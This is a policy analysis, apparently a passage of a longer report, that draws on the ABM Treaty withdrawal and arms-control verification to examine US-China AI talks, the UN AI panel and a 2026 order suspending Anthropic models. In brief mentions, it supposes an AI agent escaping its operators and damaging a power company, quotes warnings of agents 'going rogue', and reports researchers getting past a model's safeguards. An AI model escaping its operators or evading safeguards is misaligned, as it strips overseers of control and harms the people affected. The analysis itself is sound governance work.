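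The Soviet Union also broke the anti-missile treaty, which required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, before it was working. Moscow denied for years that the radar was a violation, admitted it in 1989, and then dismantled it.

Leaving the anti-missile treaty was simple by comparison. Article XV let a party withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party had to give six months' notice and name the events. The withdrawing state decided whether its supreme interests were at stake, so the other side could dispute the reasons but could not block the withdrawal under the treaty.

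Most arms treaties have a withdrawal clause of this kind. The Biological Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty both require three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state can generally leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it, and then on twelve months' notice. Withdrawal clauses make governments more willing to sign, since a powerful state may refuse a promise it can never take back, but they also make the promise less valuable to the other parties.

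A notice period can turn out to be shorter than the treaty states. In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003, it announced that it was resuming the withdrawal and needed only the one remaining day. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### The withdrawal and Russia's response

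On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. In the formal note, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It cited as "extraordinary events" the spread of weapons of mass destruction to more states and groups, and the development of long-range missiles by several states. Bush connected the decision with the attacks of 11 September, three months earlier. Concern about North Korean missiles fitted the withdrawal clause better, since the 11 September attackers had used airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped.

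President Vladimir Putin called the decision to withdraw "mistaken" but acknowledged that the United States had the right to make it. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, circulated Putin's statement in his *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*. Russia had refused an American proposal to leave the treaty jointly. Putin said the withdrawal did not threaten Russia's security because Russian missiles could get past any missile defence, and he asked for a new agreement on deep cuts in warheads. He also complained that Washington had never offered specific amendments to the treaty, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal*.

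The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. Its foreign ministry justified this by saying that the United States had never ratified START II and related agreements on missile defence, and had now left the ABM Treaty (reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II*, 2002).

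Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, judged Russia's declaration more symbolic than substantive. START II had never come into force, and three weeks earlier Bush and Putin had signed a new treaty that set a lower ceiling on deployed warheads. But START II would also have banned land-based missiles with several warheads each. These missiles tempt each side to fire first in a crisis, because one attacking warhead can destroy several on the ground. The new treaty did not ban them, so Russia could keep its old multi-warhead missiles and avoid the expense of building replacements.

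There was little other reaction. In *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (2002), Boese suggests that Moscow did not expect a working American defence soon and wanted to protect its warmer relations with Washington. The Russian defence minister called the American system "virtual". In the United States, 31 members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, arguing that a president could not end a treaty without Congress. A court dismissed their case that December.

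### Whether the cost was small or delayed

On the day the United States gave notice that it would leave the anti-missile treaty, the Arms Control Association (2001) warned of damage to American relations with Russia, China and allies, and to efforts against the spread of weapons. The day after the exit, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote that it would not cause an arms race with Russia.

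For about a decade Wolfowitz looked right. Both countries reduced their deployed warheads, and in 2010 they agreed to a limit of 1,550 each. In March 2018 Putin presented new weapons built to get around missile defences, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. This account was convenient for him, and Russia might have built some of the weapons anyway, since some of the work began in the 1980s, when the ABM Treaty was in force. But a government that plans its forces decades ahead has to prepare for defences a rival may build later, so the calm of 2002 is poor evidence that the withdrawal did no harm.

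For years, the United States also gained only modestly from leaving the treaty. By the end of 2017 it had 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than the treaty had allowed at one site, though the treaty would have barred using them to defend the whole country. Bush had justified leaving by citing the threat from terrorists and small hostile states, but the exit also freed later presidents to build defenses for other reasons. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a much larger shield, with interceptors in space, that would also defend against major powers.

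### Why verification affects the way out

A state that secretly violates a treaty gets the forbidden weapon and still benefits from other states' restraint. It would lose that benefit by withdrawing openly, but it would avoid the penalty for cheating. Good verification makes secret violation less attractive, but it doesn't necessarily make the state want to stay in the treaty.

Some invented numbers illustrate the choice. Suppose the weapon is worth 100 to a state, the others' continued restraint is worth 30, and being caught leaves it 50 worse off than having no deal at all. Suppose leaving openly is worth 80, after the others have reacted, and honest membership is worth 60. With a 10% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 112 (0.9 × 130 − 0.1 × 50), more than either alternative. At 50% it is worth only 40, so the state leaves. Leaving becomes the better choice once the chance of being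 caught exceeds about 28%. Better detection cannot persuade this state to stay, because leaving is worth more to it than honest membership. Only harsher consequences for leaving or a better deal for members could do that.

The two histories fit this reasoning but do not prove it, because the two countries also differed. The Soviet Union was a closed society with practice in hiding factories, while an American president needed Congress to pay for interceptors and engineers to test them in the open. Krasnoyarsk is a useful comparison because it involves the same Soviet government under a treaty that satellites could check. The Soviets were still tempted to cheat and did, but they were caught before long.

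Open withdrawal gave other states time to respond. Russia had six months before the American obligations ended, and the Pentagon did not plan to finish its first six silos in Alaska until September 2004. By contrast, other states knew nothing for certain about Biopreparat until it had been running for fifteen years.

### When inspection is itself a threat

States seldom agree to verification, even though it is useful. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an inspection that shows a state is keeping its word may also show how to defeat that state. A deal therefore requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would do better to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by winning an arms race. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

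Their first condition is a formula. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state keeps to the deal if

[s + t(1 − s)]R ≥ sW − k

Here s is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, t is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded, and k is what the work costs. W is what the finished weapon would add to the state's position, compared with being caught. R is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, which the state loses if its cheating is discovered. With invented values of 10% for s, 100 for W, 1 for k and 30 for R, the temptation on the right is 9, and t must be at least 22%. The state has to let inspectors in only if satellites and spies cannot detect cheating at that rate, and only then does the second condition matter. If any inspection that raises t above 15% also shows the other side where to strike, there is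 no deal, although both sides would gain from one.

Coe and Vaynman assume that a finished weapon becomes known at once, because its owner wants to use it as leverage. Biopreparat is a counterexample. If a state can hide the finished weapon as well as its development, the same numbers require a t of 30%, so the model probably understates how much monitoring some treaties need.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but could not agree on limits for aircraft. Factories that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspectors, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

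Iraq had given up its banned weapons by the late 1990s but still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled his personal security. He feared that inspections would show the United States, which was trying to overthrow him, how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this conflict between inspection and Saddam's security. That is probably too strong, since some American officials wanted him gone for other reasons, but the misreading certainly helped the case for war.

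The conflict can sometimes be eased. In talks on the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state has complied could also help, if both sides trust it. Iraq had reason to distrust the UN's inspectors, because the CIA had reportedly placed agents among them.

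### Which pattern AI resembles

States that want to limit a military technology also want to keep its civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) say in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology poses this dilemma to some degree. AI is an extreme case because the same chips and engineers can produce a commercial model or a military one, sometimes in the same building and with little visible change.

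Whether states violate an AI treaty secretly or withdraw from it openly will therefore depend on what it restricts. Limits on the number or size of data centres would be closer to the ABM Treaty, since large data centres take a long time to build and use enough electricity to attract attention. A ban on certain kinds of training runs inside permitted data centres would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat had to pose as a civilian business, whereas an AI project could operate inside a real one, with customers and a good reason for every chip it bought. A state could also benefit from a forbidden model while keeping it secret, for instance by using it in intelligence work or weapons design.

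Defectors and whistleblowers might expose an AI project sooner, because AI researchers change employers often and many speak in public, at least in the United States. But more than 30,000 people worked for Biopreparat before one of its senior scientists defected and disclosed its work. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor without inspectors, so the United States would probably ask for more inspection in China than China thought it needed in the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same disagreement during the Cold War.

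Inspecting a data centre would also expose more than inspecting a missile factory did. Someone with deep access might learn a company's training methods, find the site's weak points or copy the model's weights. Soviet inspectors could see American missiles but could not take one. Checks that reveal only whether a party is complying, as the sensor at the missile factory did, would therefore be more valuable for AI than for missiles.

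Open withdrawal from an AI treaty would give other states less warning than the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did in 2001. The United States had to build its missile silos after leaving, but a state could lawfully build data centres while still a member and start a forbidden training run the day its obligations ended. If the treaty required six months' notice and the run took three months, other states would have nine months to respond, compared with the nearly three years between Bush's notice and the planned completion of the first silos. The drafters of any AI treaty, including the proposed one against superintelligence, have to account for this when they set the notice period. A longer period would help only if other states could use it to respond to the withdrawal.

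## The American refusal of international control over AI, and the talks with China

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, but there is no treaty limiting frontier AI development for it to leave. Since early 2025 the American government has opposed giving any international body authority over AI, and it voted against a UN scientific panel even though the panel has no authority. In September 2026 it nevertheless agreed with China to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China wants a central role for the UN, but it has been no more willing than the United States to limit its own AI development.

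### From Paris to New Delhi

The refusal first drew wide attention at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said America would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on its technology companies. About sixty countries, including China, signed a closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain complained that the statement offered too little on global governance and national security, almost the opposite of Vance's objection. The statement was not binding, so signing would have constrained Washington very little, and refusing mainly served to signal its position.

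Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration was still open to working with the UN on using AI for arms control. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. Washington had rejected inspections under that convention in 2001.

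The United States signed the final declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with China and more than eighty other countries. At the same summit, Kratsios repeated that his government rejected global governance of AI. The United States could do both because the declaration consisted of shared principles and voluntary projects, and India had organised the meeting around access to AI more than its dangers. The American position had probably not softened since Paris, but the New Delhi text contained less that Washington disliked.

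In December 2025 the United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, whose members sign a non-binding declaration on securing the minerals, chips, energy and computing that AI needs. Japan, South Korea and Israel were among the first to sign, and India joined during the New Delhi summit. China is not a member. Pax Silica coordinates supply among countries that Washington regards as reliable, but gives them no say in what American companies may train or release. Washington is therefore willing to organise other countries around AI when it can choose the members and the subject, but it objects to bodies that could restrain the United States.

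### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publish a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss the report and their own experience. The Assembly planned the first for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

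Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can block the development or release of a model. The panel cannot test models, demand company records or inspect data centres, and the Dialogue produces a non-binding summary by its chairs. The panel depends on existing research, which is a serious weakness at the frontier because much of what matters about the newest models is known only inside the companies that build them. An annual report is also slow for a field in which a model may lead for only a few months.

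The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate.

That is hard to reconcile with what the panel can do, unless the worry is about what might come later. Climate change offers a precedent for that worry. Governments set up a scientific panel in 1988, it published its first report in 1990, and by 1992 states were signing a climate treaty. A scientific body can make a treaty more likely by giving negotiators an agreed set of facts. But the climate panel could not bind any country, and a government that disliked the treaty could refuse to join.

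### Trump and Kratsios at the UN in September 2026

The American position had hardened by September 2026. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt at a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He ridiculed predictions that AI could kill everyone, as MeriTalk reported, and described the competition with China as a race that one side would win outright. He also said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. He asked the world to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. American officials have since used SI for AI of every kind, but researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

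Kratsios spoke in the Security Council the next day. He said the United States had dealt with the risks itself by working with the leading laboratories on testing, setting up clearinghouses for software vulnerabilities and clarifying which existing laws cover harmful uses. He therefore saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, according to Anews. He had objected to centralised control in 2025, and now he also warned that talks, in the UN or elsewhere, must not "drift towards global governance". The United States also asked the G20, a forum of large economies, not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

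Others at the UN that week wanted more international cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres called on the countries leading in AI to share information about emerging safety risks and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil asked for regulation of AI and large technology companies. At the same Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that no single actor should dominate AI and urged governments to cooperate on its risks.

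### Whether elected governments should decide alone

Kratsios's main argument is about who has the right to decide. He told the Council that Americans elect the people who make their laws, and that other governments should likewise regulate for their own people. The argument is strong against a regulator run by officials voters cannot remove, and it explains why he speaks of sovereignty more often than of cost.

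But joining a treaty can also be an act of self-government. The Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and elected governments have joined thousands of them to get things other states would give only in exchange for commitments. Refusing every arrangement in advance may protect later Congresses from foreign control, but it also takes away their choice to make such exchanges.

His advice is also of limited use to most countries. Kenya or Peru can regulate how local companies use an American model, but it can't examine how the model was built or recall copies of an open-weight one. The information sharing that Guterres asked for would help such countries regulate for their own people while leaving release decisions to Washington.

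Congress has made little use of the authority that Kratsios claims for it. In November 2026, according to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more warnings from leading scientists and engineers lawmakers needed before regulating the industry. She wanted a pause in advanced development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Her view is far from the majority's, but the argument that elected representatives should decide is weaker while Congress has decided so little.

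### Whether a global regulator would be slow or captured

The UN's record supports the charge that it is slow. An advisory body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, and the General Assembly appointed the panel's members seventeen months later. If a regulator took that long to review a model, the developer would have replaced the model before the regulator ruled.

A defender of regulation could accept this and still want a regulator. Diplomats could agree slowly on a few thresholds, and national agencies could then apply them quickly, much as Chesterman's proposed agency would leave most enforcement to states. Slow negotiation is also a reason to begin early, since governments will have even less time after a disaster. But the thresholds might not make sense years later, when a smaller training run might produce the same capability.

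The fear that an international regulator would be captured is mostly a fear that China would capture it. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it promised to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that set them. A global regulator would be of little use without China, and many of its voting members would not be democracies.

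Voting rules could reduce the danger of capture. The International Monetary Fund gives its members votes roughly in proportion to their economic weight, and the United States has enough to block the most important decisions alone. An AI regulator could give the United States a similar veto. But China would want one too, and if both had vetoes, the regulator could not restrain either country, just as the Security Council cannot.

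National governments are open to capture too. After the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said he would accept reasonable rules but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). Companies would make the same argument. An international body at some distance from the industry might resist it more easily, although Altman and Amodei would also have influence there, and large firms can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller ones.

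Kratsios told the Council that "responsible companies" would help secure a prosperous future. The heads of two of the most important AI companies had just told the same meeting that governments needed to cooperate. Their testimony deserves some weight because stricter rules could slow their products. But it does not settle the case for a regulator, since governments can cooperate on risk without creating one.

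### Whether a pause would hand China the lead

The argument about China depends on how large the American lead is, how long a pause lasts and whether China pauses too. If the United States is eight months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed, pausing alone for three months would cut its lead to five months. If China paused for the same three months, the lead would stay at eight. If the United States were only two months ahead, pausing alone for three months would put it one month behind.

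Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If they are right, a short pause would not give China the lead. Their argument against pausing is stronger if the pause has no end date, or if Chinese developers use the time to copy American methods and so advance faster than the Americans had.

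The company leaders who called for a slowdown in September wanted a coordinated one. The American government has a better objection to this, because the United States would be giving up a known advantage without being able to check whether China was keeping its side. That is a good reason to demand verification, but a poor reason to rule out negotiating over it. Neither Trump nor Kratsios has named a form of verification that would change the American answer.

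This dispute reflects a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements and needed care. If the danger is mostly fraud and hacking, national police and prosecutors can handle much of it. Prosecution helps much less if a single accident could do irreversible damage in many countries, because it starts after the harm. Guterres warned that AI agents were already "going rogue". Someone who takes that warning seriously can still oppose a global regulator, but has much less reason to oppose sharing information about accidents.

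### China's support for the UN, and its limits

China presents itself as the defender of multilateral rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for a larger UN role and equal rights to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in the city, to coordinate rules and spread the technology. At the 2026 conference China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

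Beijing gives up little with these policies. The UN panel cannot inspect laboratories in China or the United States, and China can veto coercive measures in the Security Council. The initiative that calls for a larger UN role also calls for states to respect each other's sovereignty, a principle Beijing could cite to oppose intrusive inspection. A country that is behind in AI also has an interest in rules about sharing it, just as the Soviet Union in 1946 preferred a plan under which the Americans gave up their bombs first.

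Li's proposed organisation would also give China, as its founder, some influence over the rules. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched a decade earlier, has over a hundred members, but China holds about a quarter of the votes and can block the largest decisions. An AI organisation need not copy that arrangement, but countries that join early should still check its voting rules and who appoints its staff, because a promise of cooperation doesn't specify either. Li described a body for coordination and development, so there is little reason to expect it to license Chinese models before release.

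Beijing wants AI to spread faster, and the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China has not proposed limiting its largest training runs, and the Chinese accounts of the September and November summits mention no such limit. It could limit these runs and still pursue the plan's targets, since wide use does not require the most dangerous models possible. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expected that American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

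Xi has at least been more consistent than Trump in acknowledging that AI is dangerous. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Such statements may be sincere, since the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a technology it cannot control. They also make China look reasonable without requiring it to give anything up while the United States is refusing, and nobody can tell how much China would accept until the United States makes an offer.

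### The dialogue and incident channel

Official talks on AI between the United States and China date back to a November 2023 summit in San Francisco, according to Fudan University. Officials held one session in Geneva in May 2024. At the Beijing summit of May 2026, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails" for AI and possibly working on them together. The summit ended without a signed framework on AI, The Next Web reported. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

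They settled its form during Xi's visit to Washington in September. Each government then published its own account, and the two are almost identical on AI. EdexLive's *US President Donald Trump and China President Xi Jinping set up crisis* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet at length, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese list. The November summit produced less written agreement.

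| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, next exchange "by" November | AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, next exchange "in" November | Whether officials meet |
| Incidents (September) | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents | Very little, unless a government discloses a call |
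| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout | The wording of official documents |
| Human control (November) | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI always under human control, with no mention of the military | Almost nothing |
| Limits on development | None | None | No promise to check |

The difference in names mostly reflects Trump's preferences, but it could make later agreements ambiguous. If American officials use "SI" for everything from a chatbot to a system that outperforms all of humanity, the other side would not know which systems a promise about "SI" covers. An agreement with real obligations would need to define the term technically, for example by capability or training compute.

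Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Stan reported that American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which events would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel with the Cold War "red telephone", but the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Officials on either side could recognise such an event and knew that they had to notify the other.

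A government that has a channel for warning another will not always want to use it. Suppose an American AI agent escapes its operators and damages a Chinese power company. There is a 20% chance that Beijing mistakes this for a deliberate attack if the United States gives no warning, and a 5% chance if it does. If retaliation would do the United States 100 units of harm, a warning prevents 15 units of expected harm. Suppose admitting the accident does 10 units of harm through embarrassment and exposed secrets. The United States then makes the call. But if there is only a 30% chance that China would otherwise trace the damage to America, silence is much less risky. The expected benefit of calling falls below 10 units, so the United States keeps quiet.

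These numbers are invented, and they leave out any harm that a warning would spare China. Judging by them, the channel would probably work best for accidents the other side would notice anyway. A warning would still be valuable in those cases, because two nuclear-armed governments may misread a visible accident. But the channel would do less to reveal hidden accidents, which other countries can learn about only from a warning.

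A crisis line helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon. The September list also includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI accident involves a weapon, that memorandum may help as much as the special channel.

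Bessent gave the fullest account of what the Americans expected from the talks in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Six weeks after the summit, he still described the channel as something they had agreed to establish.

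The exchange on testing may be the most useful part. If each side knows how the other looks for dangerous capabilities, it can better judge the other's assurances, and a good safety test may help both without revealing how to build a stronger model. But some tests reveal weaknesses. A detailed method for testing whether a model can break into a power grid can also be used to choose a model for that purpose. Arms inspections were limited by the same conflict between checking compliance and exposing sensitive information.

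The talks also seem inconsistent with the American vote against the UN panel. The United States was prepared to discuss testing with its main rival but objected to forty scientists summarising published research. The most likely explanation is that a bilateral dialogue has no other members and no secretariat, and either side can end it. Kratsios made a similar distinction after the September summit, when he wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue so long as it did not become global governance.

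### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The two leaders did issue a written joint declaration with President Putin that day, which said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

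The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control at all times. It does not report him mentioning weapons or military decisions. His words are compatible with Bessent's, but they do not show that China had accepted what Bessent described.

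Bessent described the agreement in several ways during one interview. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broadest of these commitments might rule out some existing air defence systems, which can fire on incoming missiles faster than a person could approve each shot. The narrowest would allow an officer to order an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

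"Involved" is also vague, since it covers both an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets and one who can only switch the system off. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people. He also said that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their enemies. An army that depends on speed for its advantage has a strong reason to make human approval quick and superficial.

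The effect of earlier proposals to limit military AI depended heavily on how they defined their terms. In 2018 China supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn beyond human expectations, which hardly any army would want. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but left commanders to decide what was appropriate. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI at a conference in Spain, although 35 other countries signed it.

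The closest precedent for the Shenzhen understanding is a statement from Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, so neither could later deny having made the commitment. Like the Shenzhen understanding, the commitment could not be verified, but it concerned one identifiable decision. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

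Outsiders would find a breach very hard to detect. Analysts can count launchers and ships in satellite images, but they cannot see whether an officer considered a strike or merely approved an AI's recommendation. Investigators might find records after a war, if the army that kept them allowed it. Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to check for much the same reason. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work nine days after the summit.

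An oral understanding may still have some use. A Chinese or American officer who objects to a fully automatic system can now cite his own president, and diplomats can try to put the understanding in writing. It may also slightly reassure each government about the other's intentions, but neither can safely plan its forces on that assurance. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

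### Talks without a limit

Bessent saw no conflict between the Shenzhen understanding and the AI race. He told CNBC that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead, and that its laboratories' progress was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The US government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he told the same summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may mean that he will accept only rules he has negotiated with Xi, though neither leader has published any.

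The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other of undefined incidents and, if Bessent's account is accurate, to keep people involved in some military decisions. Either could train a much more powerful model tomorrow without breaking any of these promises. Verification could not change that, because neither government has agreed to a limit that could be verified. The talks also give no say to other countries, whose citizens would live with the results. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but the American host had already asked the group to leave AI alone.

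## The order that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The United States has not promised China that it will limit AI development, but in June 2026 it imposed a limit on an American company. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, to keep its two newest models from all foreign nationals worldwide. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order eighteen days later. Allied governments had no say in the ban and could only lobby for its end.

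### A voluntary scheme with a bar on licensing

Ten days before the ban, Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such a move. He had put off an earlier version because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme to give the government an early look at models that are good at hacking.

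Under this scheme, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of its hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

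The order also barred officials from interpreting this part as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still asked whether the government might use its early access to extract concessions from developers. Because the threshold is classified, officials could review more or fewer models without telling the public.

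The bar on licensing applied to only one section of the order. Another section preserved every power that agencies already had by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of companies and institutions in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them. A person close to the company told Reuters that the American government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

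Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it failed to. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. It shut down both models, left its older ones online, and published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the order a misunderstanding.

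Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day after that. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The number of signatories later passed 170, DW reported. They argued that the ban took the strongest tools away from the people who defend computer systems while China's abilities were advancing quickly.

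On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list named more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Fable 5, the weaker version, remained under the ban. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from a copy of the letter.

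He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. The law no longer required a licence for Anthropic's other Glasswing partners, American or foreign, but Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government over their access.

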